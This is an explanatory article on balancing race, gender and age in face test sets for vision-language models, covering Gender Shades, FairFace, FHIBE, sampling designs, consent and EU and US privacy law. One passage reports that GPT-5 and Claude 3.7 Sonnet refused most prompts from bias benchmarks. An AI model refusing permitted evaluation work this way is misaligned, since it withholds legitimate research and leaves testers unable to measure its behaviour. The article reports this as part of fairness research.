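# Balancing race and gender in face test sets for vision-language models

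## Why face test sets are divided by race and gender

A face test set is a collection of face photographs that researchers use to test whether an AI system works equally well, and behaves the same way, for different people. Each photograph is labelled with the person's race and gender, and sometimes their age or skin tone, so that researchers can compare the results for, say, Black women and white men. Computer vision researchers first built these sets for programs that did a single job, such as recognising a face or guessing a person's gender. They now also use them to test vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text together and can do a much wider range of tasks involving faces.

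### What a vision-language model does with a face

*An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) sorts VLMs into four overlapping families by training method. For face tests, it is enough to distinguish models that produce a matching score from models that produce text.

A contrastive model scores how well a text matches an image. The best-known one is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers scaled to length one. During training, the model takes a batch of captioned images and computes the similarity of every image to every caption, which gives a square table. *Generative Models* (2026) describes each row of this table as a multiple-choice problem (which caption belongs to this image?) and each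 column as the reverse. Training moves the vectors of true pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart.

To make CLIP name an attribute, a tester writes one short text for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man", and takes the text with the highest similarity. If v is the image's vector and t₁ to t_K are the vectors of the K texts, the score for answer k is

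score(k) = exp(v·t_k / τ) / Σⱼ exp(v·tⱼ / τ)

where τ is a constant that sets how strongly the scores favour the best match. The scores always add up to one, whatever the texts say. So if "criminal" is on the list, as it was in the first bias test of CLIP, every face gets some score for it, and the model has no way to decline.

Image search uses the same similarities. The tester chooses one text, such as "a photo of a doctor", and ranks a set of portraits by how well each one matches it.

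Generative VLMs, such as GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, answer in words. Like CLIP, they usually have an image encoder, but another component converts the encoder's output into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes the reply. CLIP has no decoder, as Bordes and colleagues point out, so it cannot write a caption or answer an open question. A user can show a generative VLM a portrait and ask how old the person is or what salary the person should get, and the reply may be a number, a paragraph or a refusal.

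### Questions with a right answer and questions without one

For some questions about a face, the tester already knows the answer, so the test consists of counting mistakes and comparing error rates between groups. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, call a difference in these rates a performance disparity. They count it as only one type of harm, and their guidance does not cover outputs that stereotype or demean people.

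Other questions can't be answered from a face. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) show a model two versions of one photograph, edited so that only the apparent race or gender differs, and ask which person earns more, which is better educated, and which the user would feel more comfortable approaching. In another task, the model is given a portrait, an occupation and a short biography and must recommend a salary in dollars. Testers can't compute an error rate for these tasks, so they compare how often each group gets the favourable answer or how high its recommended salaries are.

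Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) note in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* that comparing output rates requires no true labels, only the group each person belongs to. Comparing accuracy also requires the correct answer for every face.

Good accuracy also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. In *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, Konavoor, Dandekar and Panat (2025) sorted 220 face photographs by perceived gender and measured how close a contrastive model placed them to 150 short statements about occupations and activities, from domestic to technical work. They also shuffled the gender labels to estimate how much association would appear if gender made no difference. A model could correctly classify the gender of every face in such a set and still place the women closer to statements about housework, which a standard accuracy score would not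 show.

Generative VLMs pose a further problem because they may not answer. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) drew 300 prompts from each of four bias benchmarks. GPT-5 refused between 49% and 97% of them, depending on the benchmark, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused between 81% and 100%. Both models date from 2025 and have successors, so the exact rates are out of date. But when any model refuses this often, the answers it does give may not be typical of its behaviour.

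Hirota and colleagues get around this by attaching the photograph as if it were the user's own, with a note such as "I've attached my photo", and then asking for something unrelated, like a story about an imaginary person. If the model is unbiased, the characters should have the same spread of jobs whichever group the person in the photograph belongs to. None of the models they checked for refusals declined these requests.

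### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which predates CLIP, made it common to split faces by two attributes at once. It measured how accurately commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ labelled portraits "male" or "female". Joy Buolamwini began the study in 2016 as a master's thesis at MIT, after struggling with face detection software, according to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, a page from the Algorithmic Justice League, which she founded.

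They first looked at who was in two existing sets. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 public figures, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and 4.4% were darker-skinned women. In Adience, a larger set for testing gender classifiers, the figures were 86.2% and 7.4%. (A caption in the paper mistakenly attributes the 4.4% to Adience, and Barocas and colleagues repeat the mistake.) The 4.4% in IJB-A is 22 women, far too few to measure an error rate precisely.

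Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They picked countries whose parliaments had many women: Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa for darker skin, and Iceland, Finland and Sweden for lighter skin. Politicians were useful subjects because they are public figures whose portraits were online under permissive licences, with fairly uniform pose and lighting. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step scale that doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru then merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker", because a skin type judged from a photograph can easily be one step off. They inferred gender from names, titles and appearance.

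In April and May 2017 the three services misclassified these shares of each group:

| Group | Share of the set | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The Face++ results are the best argument for looking at both attributes together. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% for darker faces and 4.7% for lighter ones, but nearly all of its errors on darker faces were on women. Darker men were the group it classified best. A table that reported skin type and gender separately would not have shown this, and the errors would have looked like a general problem with darker skin.

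Differences between the photographs could have explained the gap. Roughly 570 of the 589 darker-skinned people were members of African parliaments, and the European portraits tended to be higher in resolution and vary less in pose. To test this, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the 437 South Africans alone, whose portraits were sharp and consistent and included both lighter and darker skin. The error rates for darker-skinned women stayed about as high, at 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. This is fairly good evidence that image quality doesn't explain the gap, but the comparison group is small. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, and although no service misclassified any of them, a true error rate of one in ten could still produce that result by chance.

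It is less clear whether skin tone itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or woman, that were rare in the training data. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) describes a later experiment in which Muthukumar found that skin type had minimal effect on an open-source gender classifier. Because that was a different program, the finding doesn't show what caused the errors in the commercial ones, but it is a reason to treat Buolamwini and Gebru's result as a gap between groups of people and leave the cause open. Skin tone is also a poor stand-in for race, an objection Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) raise in *FairFace* to explain why they label their own face set by race instead.

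Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same portraits through the services again in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and the error rate for darker women had dropped by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The difference between the best and worst group had fallen to about 1.5 points at Microsoft and 3.6 at Face++, but was still almost 17 at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker women. Public naming probably caused some of the improvement at the first three companies, but nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so there is no way to tell how much those two had improved without being named. Better scores on these 1,270 portraits may also not carry over to ordinary snapshots. IBM later stopped developing face-based systems, and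 Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments.

### How an overall score hides a gap

Microsoft's service classified 93.7% of the parliamentarians correctly, but its accuracy was much lower for darker women. An overall score is an average of the group scores, weighted by each group's share of the photographs, so it changes when the mix of faces changes. IBM's classifier, for example, had an overall error rate of 12.1% on the parliamentarians. If its error rate for each of the four groups stayed the same but the mix of people matched IJB-A, its overall error rate would be about 5.1%.

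The mix can even reverse the ranking of two models. Take two invented models and two groups of people:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Overall, 80/20 set | Overall, 50/50 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 80% | 94.4% | 89% |
| Model B | 94% | 92% | 93.6% | 93% |

Model A scores 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 80 = 94.4 on the 80/20 set and beats model B, but it loses by four points on the 50/50 set. The two models tie when group 1 makes up 75% of the photographs.

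Both overall scores are correct. If four out of five users belong to group 1, model A will make fewer mistakes in total, 56 per thousand faces against 64 for model B. But 40 of model A's 56 mistakes will be on the 200 faces from group 2, where model B would make 16. Using a 50/50 set gives both groups the same weight in the total, which is a choice about how much errors on each group should count.

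Reporting each group's score separately, which researchers call disaggregated evaluation, avoids this problem. In the table, the group columns are the same for both sets. Barocas and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a system is right about all 90 people from one group and wrong about all 10 from another, but still has an overall accuracy of 90%.

### Cells and two kinds of balance

Balancing the set matters even when testers report every group separately, because a score for a tiny group, such as the 22 women in IJB-A, is mostly noise. Barocas and colleagues therefore ask for roughly balanced groups, with enough data on each, when an evaluation is meant to give conclusive evidence about people in general. Testers usually balance a set by stratified sampling, dividing the available images into groups and drawing a planned number at random from each.

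A cell is a group that combines several attributes, such as Black women aged 20 to 29. A test set has marginal balance if, for each attribute taken alone, every group has the same number of faces. It has joint balance if every cell has the same number of faces. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina et al., 2022) mentions a documentation format, the Dataset Nutrition Label, that covers both the marginal and the joint distribution of a dataset.

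A test set of 200 faces could contain 90 Black men, 10 Black women, 10 white men and 90 white women. Half are Black and half are women, so the set has perfect marginal balance. If a model gets half of the Black women wrong and everyone else right, it makes five errors, and the tester reports an error rate of 5% for Black people and 5% for women. With 50 faces in each of the four groups, the same model would have an error rate of 25% for both, and the tester would have enough faces of Black women to locate the problem.

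The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark came fairly close to joint balance, with between 21% and 30% of its people in each of four cells. Each added attribute multiplies the number of cells. Seven race groups and two genders make 14 cells, and adding five age bands makes 70, so a set of 1,000 photographs has only about 14 faces per cell.

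## How faces are chosen and balanced

To fill 14 or 70 cells, a researcher needs a source with enough faces for the rarest cell. Most face sets come from web searches, photographs of celebrities and other public figures, large photo archives, or people whom researchers recruit. Each source over-represents some kinds of people and photographs, and balancing the groups afterwards doesn't undo that. If a search engine mostly returns actors, a set built from its results will still be mostly actors after the numbers of Black and white faces are made equal.

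### Where the faces come from

UTKFace, which VLM testers often use, was built partly by keyword search. It began as training data for a program that makes a face look older or younger. For *Age Progression/Regression by Conditional Adversarial Autoencoder*, Zhang, Song and Qi (2017) took about 3,000 images from two existing collections, Morph and CACD. These had few babies and few very old people, so they collected another 7,670 images by searching Bing and Google for terms such as "baby", "teenager" and "15 years old". This gave them 10,670 faces, spread evenly over gender and age.

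The version researchers download today is about twice that size. AICIP, the University of Tennessee lab behind the set, says it has more than 20,000 faces and five race labels: White, Black, Asian, Indian and Others, which includes Latino and Middle Eastern people. Kärkkäinen and Joo list UTKFace as balanced on race in their comparison of face sets, but Zhang and colleagues report balance only on gender and age.

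A search engine returns the pictures that best match the query. Kärkkäinen and Joo warn that a query like "Asian boy" may return stereotypical faces or celebrities instead of a cross-section of the public. This is a problem for a bias test because the faces already fit somebody's idea of the group. They also used vectors from a face recognition program to measure how similar the faces within each set are, and found more clusters of near-identical faces in UTKFace than in FairFace. This is weak evidence, since the same program placed the faces in a mostly white set of newspaper photographs far apart, probably because it had been trained mainly on white faces and was better at telling them apart.

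Celebrity photographs are easy to collect in bulk, and the person's age and gender can often be looked up by name. CelebA has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, or about 20 per person, according to the University of Central Florida's *CelebA* page. When Fabris and colleagues surveyed 558 articles on algorithmic fairness, CelebA was the only face set among the nine most used datasets. But Kärkkäinen and Joo point out that actors may be better looking than most people and politicians may be older. Professionals also take most of the pictures. Celebrity sets tend to be mostly white, although their gender split is usually closer to even.

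Professional portraits can also hide failures. In August 2019, Kärkkäinen and Joo ran four commercial gender classifiers on FairFace's everyday snapshots. Microsoft's service found no face in about 19% of them and missed men more often than women in every race group. Earlier audits that used clean frontal portraits had not reported this problem.

A photo archive such as Flickr shows ordinary people, at odd angles and in bad light, but it favours people who upload photographs and the friends and strangers they photograph. If researchers want images that others may reuse, they are also limited to uploaders who chose a permissive licence. Most of these people live in rich countries. An estimated 48.3% of the images in COCO, a general image set drawn from Flickr, come from North America, 34.2% from Europe and 3.0% from Africa, according to figures in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical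 AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025). Software also has to find the faces in an archive, so any face the detector misses never enters the set.

Researchers can choose what kinds of people to recruit, but they are limited to those their recruiters can reach. Meta recruited participants for two sets of videos called Casual Conversations. The first set's videos all came from North America. The second set drew 49.8% from Asia and Oceania, 42.5% from Latin America and the Caribbean, and none from Africa.

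Recruits' pictures also tend to be less varied than web images. Xiang and colleagues compared several sets using the Vendi score, which is higher when the images in a set are more varied. Their own recruited set, FHIBE, scored 69.6, above the two Casual Conversations sets (28.7 and 41.9) but below three sets of web images (86.2 to 151.2). People in FHIBE tend to stand near the camera and in the middle of the frame. Xiang and colleagues think this is probably partly why models did better on FHIBE than on web images in many tasks.

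### How FairFace reached seven groups

Of the face test sets, FairFace most directly tackles the racial skew of a photo archive. Kärkkäinen and Joo began with YFCC100M, a public collection of Flickr images released by Yahoo. Nobody had labelled the archive by race, so they couldn't draw equal numbers from each race. Many of the photographs were labelled with the country where they were taken, and they used this as a rough stand-in for race.

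They first took 7,125 faces at random from the whole archive, ignoring location, and paid workers to label them. From these labels they estimated the demographic make-up of each country's photographs. Then they enlarged the set in stages, adjusting how many images they took from each country so that white faces would not dominate. If they take n_c faces from country c, and a share p_cr of that country's faces belongs to race r, then the expected number of faces of race r is

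N_r = Σ_c n_c × p_cr

Suppose 80% of the faces in one country's photographs are white and 10% are Black, while in another country 5% are white and 85% are Black. A researcher who takes 1,000 faces from the first country and 875 from the second can expect about 844 white and 844 Black faces. Kärkkäinen and Joo had to balance seven groups across many countries in this way, and their starting estimates were rough. If only 20 of the first 7,125 faces came from some country, a group's measured share of 50% there could be off by about 22 percentage points either way.

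Once FairFace had enough white faces from the United States and Europe, it stopped sampling from those places. This balanced the totals for each race but also tied race to geography, because the faces added later to fill the other groups came from elsewhere. A Black person in FairFace is therefore less likely to be American than if sampling had continued everywhere.

The list of groups also changed along the way. Kärkkäinen and Joo started from the US Census Bureau's categories, counted Latino as a race, and made Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people separate groups. They found very few Native Americans, Native Hawaiians or other Pacific Islanders and dropped those categories. Excluding the United States from the later rounds probably made this shortage worse, since many of these people live there. A test on FairFace can't show how a model treats them, even if the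 other seven groups are well balanced.

The finished set has 108,501 images. Most come from Flickr, with some from Twitter, online newspapers and other websites. Kärkkäinen and Joo kept only faces at least 50 pixels wide and high. They also discarded any face on which two rounds of workers couldn't agree, so the set over-represents people whose race, gender and age look obvious to strangers.

The published 2021 paper describes the sampling in almost the same words as Kärkkäinen and Joo's 2019 preprint, with the same starting sample, exclusions and total. Its claim about the result is slightly stronger. The preprint's abstract describes "an emphasis of balanced race composition", while the published abstract describes the set as balanced on race, and the published conclusion describes it as balanced on gender and age too.

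FairFace's images are cropped photographs of real people, but some later descriptions of the dataset are wrong. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (Berg, Hall and colleagues, 2022), a paper on reducing bias in contrastive models, calls the images "GAN-generated faces" (a GAN is a type of image generator) and says the generator was trained on the Flickr archive. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's measured scores, but a reader who believed it might worry about flaws left by the generator or assume that no real person's privacy was at stake.

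### Even totals, uneven cells

FairFace's race groups are much closer in size than those of most earlier sets, but they aren't equal. AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition*, give these counts for the two downloadable parts of the set. They call the smaller part the test split, which Kärkkäinen and Joo call the validation set.

| Race label | Training split | Validation split |
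|---|---|---|
| White | 16,527 | 2,085 |
| Latino | 13,367 | 1,623 |
| Indian | 12,319 | 1,516 |
| East Asian | 12,287 | 1,550 |
| Black | 12,233 | 1,556 |
| Southeast Asian | 10,795 | 1,415 |
| Middle Eastern | 9,216 | 1,209 |
| Total | 86,744 | 10,954 |

FairFace's training split has 79% more white faces than Middle Eastern ones. The training and validation splits total 97,698 images, so the public download is missing about 10,800 of the dataset's 108,501 images.

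Age is far less balanced. AlDahoul and colleagues merged the nine age bands into five and found that 52% of the training faces were aged 20 to 39 and 4% were 60 or over. Krug and Stober (2025), in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, counted the training images in all 126 combinations of seven races, two genders and the original nine age bands. An even split would put about 688 images in each combination, but the largest, White women aged 20 to 29, has 2,972, and the smallest, Middle Eastern women over 70, has 22.

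Most of this imbalance comes from the sampling method. Taking more photographs from a country adds people at whatever ages they appear on Flickr, and many of them are in their twenties. Kärkkäinen and Joo controlled the number of faces per country, which changes the race totals, but they describe no similar adjustment for age.

The validation split matters most for VLM tests because testers often keep the training split for other purposes. Berg and colleagues, for example, trained their debiasing method on FairFace and measured gender bias on the validation images. If the validation split has the same proportions as the training split, it contains about three Middle Eastern women over 70.

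Krug and Stober reduced the imbalance by capping each cell at 640 images, chosen at random from cells that had more. The largest cell then had 29 times as many images as the smallest, down from 135 times. For one experiment, they capped cells at 128 images, which brings the ratio below six.

A cap can only remove images, so the group of Middle Eastern women over 70 stays at 22 images. Perfect joint balance would mean cutting every cell down to that number, leaving 2,772 images and discarding 97% of the split. A tester who wants to keep more images can merge age bands, leave some ages out, or look for more photographs of underrepresented groups. Copying the 22 images until there are 640 would make the table look balanced but add no new people. Because subsampling is random, two testers using "balanced FairFace" may have different faces, so their scores can differ slightly even for the same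 model. Publishing the list of selected images solves this by letting other testers use the same faces.

Kärkkäinen and Joo made a smaller balanced set to test commercial services. They drew 7,476 faces, with equal numbers from each race, gender and age group, which gives 534 faces for each pairing of race and gender. They left out everyone under 20 because workers often couldn't tell a child's gender. The set probably isn't balanced across every combination of race, gender and age band. With six adult age bands, that would require 89 faces per combination, and the training split has far fewer than 89 Middle Eastern women over 70. They must have used wider age bands, balanced age separately from the other attributes, or found those faces elsewhere.

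### FHIBE and the limits of recruiting

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI published in *Nature* in November 2025, has 10,318 images of 1,981 recruited people from 81 countries and areas. The paid participants gave their consent, sent in photographs of themselves, and reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. Each could submit up to ten pictures, including old ones, as long as their clothes and the settings varied.

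Most FHIBE images come from regions that are underrepresented in web images. Africa supplies 44.7%, Asia and Oceania 40.6%, North America 6.0%, Europe 4.4%, and Latin America and the Caribbean 4.2%. Economies that the World Bank classifies as lower-middle-income supply 71.5%, and low-income economies only 0.3%. This makes FHIBE useful for finding problems that a mostly American set would miss. It is much less useful for learning how a model treats groups such as Black Europeans, because most of its pictures of people with African ancestry probably come from Africa.

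Sony asked its recruiting companies for roughly equal numbers of people in 50 groups. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, say that these groups combined age, pronouns and ancestry. The total fits five age bands, two sets of pronouns and five world regions. Sony also reduced oversized groups by random selection. Even so, FHIBE is roughly balanced only on pronouns. It has too many young people and people of African and Asian ancestry, and too few older and lighter-skinned people. The datasheet nevertheless describes FHIBE as "demographically balanced" in its opening section.

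The entry rules explain part of this. Participants had to be adults, answer at least two of three English questions correctly, and have pictures from a digital camera or phone released in 2011 or later. People living in mainland China, countries under US sanctions, or California, Illinois, Texas or Washington state could not take part. Older people were hard to find, so the recruiting companies offered more money for their photographs.

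The higher pay may have attracted cheats. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 images because they suspected that someone other than the person pictured had submitted them, perhaps after finding them online. The removed images were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin, and people with ancestry from Europe, the Americas or Oceania. The checks protected people from having their pictures used without consent, but they also removed images of groups that FHIBE already had too few of.

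FHIBE's finest breakdown groups images by age band, pronouns, skin tone and ancestry subregion, such as Eastern Africa, which gives 1,234 cells with at least one image. The largest has 1,129 images and the median has nine. Without ancestry, there are 92 cells and the median rises to 42. The ancestry cells overlap because a person who reported ancestry from two subregions counts in both, and someone who answered only "Africa" counts in every African subregion.

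A cell of nine images may contain only two people, because the people who submitted pictures have an average of six each. When Xiang and colleagues compared the best and worst served groups, they included only groups with at least ten people. The long list of cells can help spot where a model might have trouble, but most of the cells are too small to confirm it.

### How to divide a fixed number of faces

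Wherever the faces come from, a tester has to decide how many to include from each group. The three common designs are equal allocation, proportionate allocation, and matching the population that will use the system.

In an invented example, 80% of the faces in an archive belong to group A and 20% to group B. A company wants to use a model in a country where 10% of users belong to A and 90% to B. The model gets 10% of A's faces wrong and 20% of B's. The tester can label at most 1,000 faces, each of a different person. The table gives the expected results, with 95% margins of error in percentage points.

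| Design | Faces from A and B | Error rate in the set | Margin on the gap between groups | Margin on the users' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 500 and 500 | 15% | ±4.4 | ±3.2 |
| Proportionate to the archive | 800 and 200 | 12% | ±5.9 | ±5.0 |
| Matched to users | 100 and 900 | 19% | ±6.4 | ±2.4 |

The 95% margin of error on the gap between two groups' error rates is 1.96 × √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B), where p is a group's error rate and n is its number of faces. If n is small for either group, the margin stays large however many faces the other group has.

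Equal allocation is the best default for testing whether a model treats groups differently. For a fixed number of faces, it gives close to the most precise comparison, and the tester doesn't have to guess which group the model will do worse on. However, the overall score reflects a mix of groups that doesn't match any real population, and it depends on how the tester defines the groups. In a set divided equally among FairFace's seven groups, East and Southeast Asian people together make up 29% of the faces. If the tester merged them into one of six equal groups, they would make up 17%, and the overall score could change even though the model was the same.

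Proportionate allocation is the right choice for testing how a model performs on the source collection itself, for example for a newspaper that wants to search its own picture library. It also suits a tester who needs a smaller version of a large benchmark that gives about the same overall score, perhaps because running a generative VLM on every image costs too much. FairLens, a bias test for VLMs, allocates its faces this way.

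A proportionate sample keeps every imbalance of the larger set. For example, a proportionate sample of 1,000 faces from FairFace's training split would include about 34 White women in their twenties and probably no Middle Eastern women over 70. Calling such a sample "stratified" is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean "balanced".

A test set that matches the users estimates how often the system will fail once people in a particular place start using it, which is what a buyer or regulator is likely to ask. In the example, the archive's own mix suggests an error rate of 12%, but the users would see 19%. Matching requires good information about who the users are, and a country's census may not provide it, since the people who use an app can be much younger or richer than the public. A set matched to one country may also be wrong for another, and general-purpose VLMs have users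 in so many places that no single mix describes them. This design also tests small minorities poorly, because a group that makes up 1% of users gets ten faces out of 1,000.

A tester who wants to compare the groups and also estimate the error rate across all users can start with equal groups and weight each group's error rate by its share of users. In the example, that gives 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 20% = 19%, the same as in the matched set. The margin of error is 3.2 points instead of 2.4, but the comparison between groups is much more precise, and the tester can use new weights for another country without collecting new photographs. The weighting assumes that the faces in each group resemble the users from that group. If group B includes older users but its faces in the test set are all of people in their twenties, no choice of weights for A and B will correct the result.

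## Consent, privacy law and misuse of labelled faces

Adding faces from an underrepresented group requires photographing more of its members or finding existing pictures of them. The people pictured have an interest in how their images are used, but most builders of face sets never asked for their consent.

### Sets built without asking

Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 sets of images of people that researchers have used to test fairness. Most came from scraping websites or from other scraped sets. Only four mention consent. The makers of two of these, the Chicago Face Database and the second Casual Conversations set, don't explain how they obtained it. The makers of a third, Dollar Street, do explain this, but they did not list AI development among the purposes people agreed to.

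A Creative Commons licence deals with copyright, which normally belongs to the photographer, but many researchers assume they need no other permission. If a man uploads his wedding pictures under an open licence, he lets others copy them, but his guests have not agreed to this or to strangers labelling them by race. The Flickr photographs in FairFace have this problem.

The creators of seven well-known sets among the 27 have withdrawn them, usually without giving a reason, though Xiang and colleagues connect the withdrawals with growing criticism of scraping. IJB-A, the US government benchmark, is also no longer available. Images from withdrawn sets often survive in other sets that reused them. Withdrawals make old results hard to check, because careful researchers won't use a withdrawn set even if they can still get a copy.

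### What consent cost FHIBE

Sony AI paid its recruiting companies nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images, or about $10.75 each. It spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. Only 10,318 images reached the published set, FHIBE, so each cost about $74, or roughly $380 per person pictured. These figures exclude the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers, who spent at least part of two to three years on FHIBE. GeoDE, a set of 61,940 images without human subjects, cost $1.08 per image, also excluding researchers' time.

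Sony required the recruiting companies to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time a task took. The median pay for the people pictured was 12 times that minimum. The dollar amounts were probably modest, since Sony paid under $11 per image, including whatever the recruiting companies kept.

Sony also discarded 5,855 FHIBE images, a fifth of those it had collected, because of problems with consent or copyright forms. Even then, some people may not have submitted their own pictures. After removing suspicious images, Xiang and colleagues picked 400 of the remaining 2,017 people at random, searched for them online, and found 14. They removed those 14, but at the same rate, several dozen of the people they didn't search for would also be found online. Some of these people may have submitted photographs they had already posted themselves.

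Some of the safeguards probably made scarce groups even harder to recruit. Sony told the companies not to reward participants for recruiting others, and not to help anyone sign up beyond ordinary technical support, so that nobody would feel pressured or rush through the consent form. These rules were sensible, but they favoured people who are comfortable with online forms, and there were already too few older participants.

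### When someone withdraws

People in FHIBE can withdraw some or all of their data at any time and keep their pay. According to Hutiri and Hoag, Sony confirms the person's identity, handles the request within 30 days, and publishes a new version without the images. It then emails everyone who downloaded the old version and tells them to delete it, as the terms of use require. Sony keeps a list of these users but doesn't track what they do with the images, so it has to trust them to comply. Withdrawal doesn't affect software and publications that already use the images.

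One person's withdrawal can change a small group's score much more than a large group's. Suppose a group has ten people, each with one photograph, and a model gets two of the photographs wrong. If one of the two people in those photographs withdraws, the error rate falls from 20% to 11%, although the model is the same. The group would also fall below the ten-person minimum that Xiang and colleagues set for comparing groups.

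Sony plans to replace a withdrawn image with the closest match on pronouns, age group and regional ancestry, "if possible". Matches will be easiest to find in large groups, where losing one image matters least. Because users have to delete old versions, nobody can rerun an earlier test on exactly the same faces. Testers can reduce these problems by recruiting spare people for small groups and reporting the dataset version and the number of people in each group.

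Most people in scraped sets have no comparable choice, since they don't know that they are in one.

### European law on race labels

In the European Union, a racial label can raise more legal problems than the photograph itself. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, an annotated copy of the EU's rule on bias testing, these include racial or ethnic origin, health, sexual orientation, and biometric data that serves to identify a person. Gender is not on the list. Under recital 51 of the GDPR, a photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that make it possible to identify the person. But labelling a photograph "Black" or "East Asian" very probably makes the file a record of racial origin, whatever the tester does with the picture.

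The tester then needs one of the GDPR's exceptions, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law. The EU's AI Act provides a public-interest exception for finding and correcting bias. Until July 2026 this exception was in Article 10(5) and covered only companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems, such as hiring software. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor hiring software, points out that the exception also applied only before a system went on the market.

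The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), one of its "digital omnibus" laws to simplify digital rules, took effect on 27 July 2026. It deleted Article 10(5) and moved the exception to a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and those that develop or use other AI systems and models. A company can therefore now rely on it to test a general-purpose VLM. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

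- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and applies up-to-date security, such as replacing names with codes.
- It controls and records who has access.
- It doesn't pass the data to other parties or let them see it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
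- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

These conditions suit a private test much better than a shared benchmark. A company could label faces by race to test its own VLM, but it might have to delete them before its next model was ready. It would also have to explain why computer-generated faces weren't good enough. It could not publish the set under this exception, so a public set needs another legal basis, which for FHIBE is consent.

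The ban on access by others complicates testing a VLM that runs on another company's servers. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the conditions into a checklist that includes ensuring no outsider can reach the data through cloud storage or a testing environment. A tester could send only the photographs and withhold the race labels, but it is unclear whether that would satisfy the ban.

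The permission already applies, but developers of high-risk systems do not have to examine their data for bias until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 4a creates no duty to test other systems. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) notes that neither the AI Act nor the GDPR specifies how to measure bias. The choice of groups and scores is left largely to companies and future standards.

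European data protection authorities wanted a narrower exception. In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, they asked for a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. They also wanted to allow the use of sensitive data only where the risk from bias was serious enough, according to a summary on Mondaq. The final rule has no separate test of seriousness for systems outside the high-risk group. It requires only that the possible bias be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues that the original exception could weaken data protection because it let companies judge for themselves what was necessary, without guidance. This objection is stronger now that many more organisations can use the exception.

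A separate omnibus proposal would amend the GDPR to add an exception for sensitive data in AI development and a legal basis for biometric identity checks, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states would keep the existing definition of personal data. The Commission had wanted to narrow it. On 19 November, with the proposal still before legislators, a coalition urged them in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026) not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification.

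### Biometric lawsuits in the United States

In the United States, much of the legal risk comes from state law. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for damages of $1,000, or $5,000 if the company acted recklessly or intentionally. The act exempts photographs, but the exemption doesn't necessarily protect a company that measures the faces in them.

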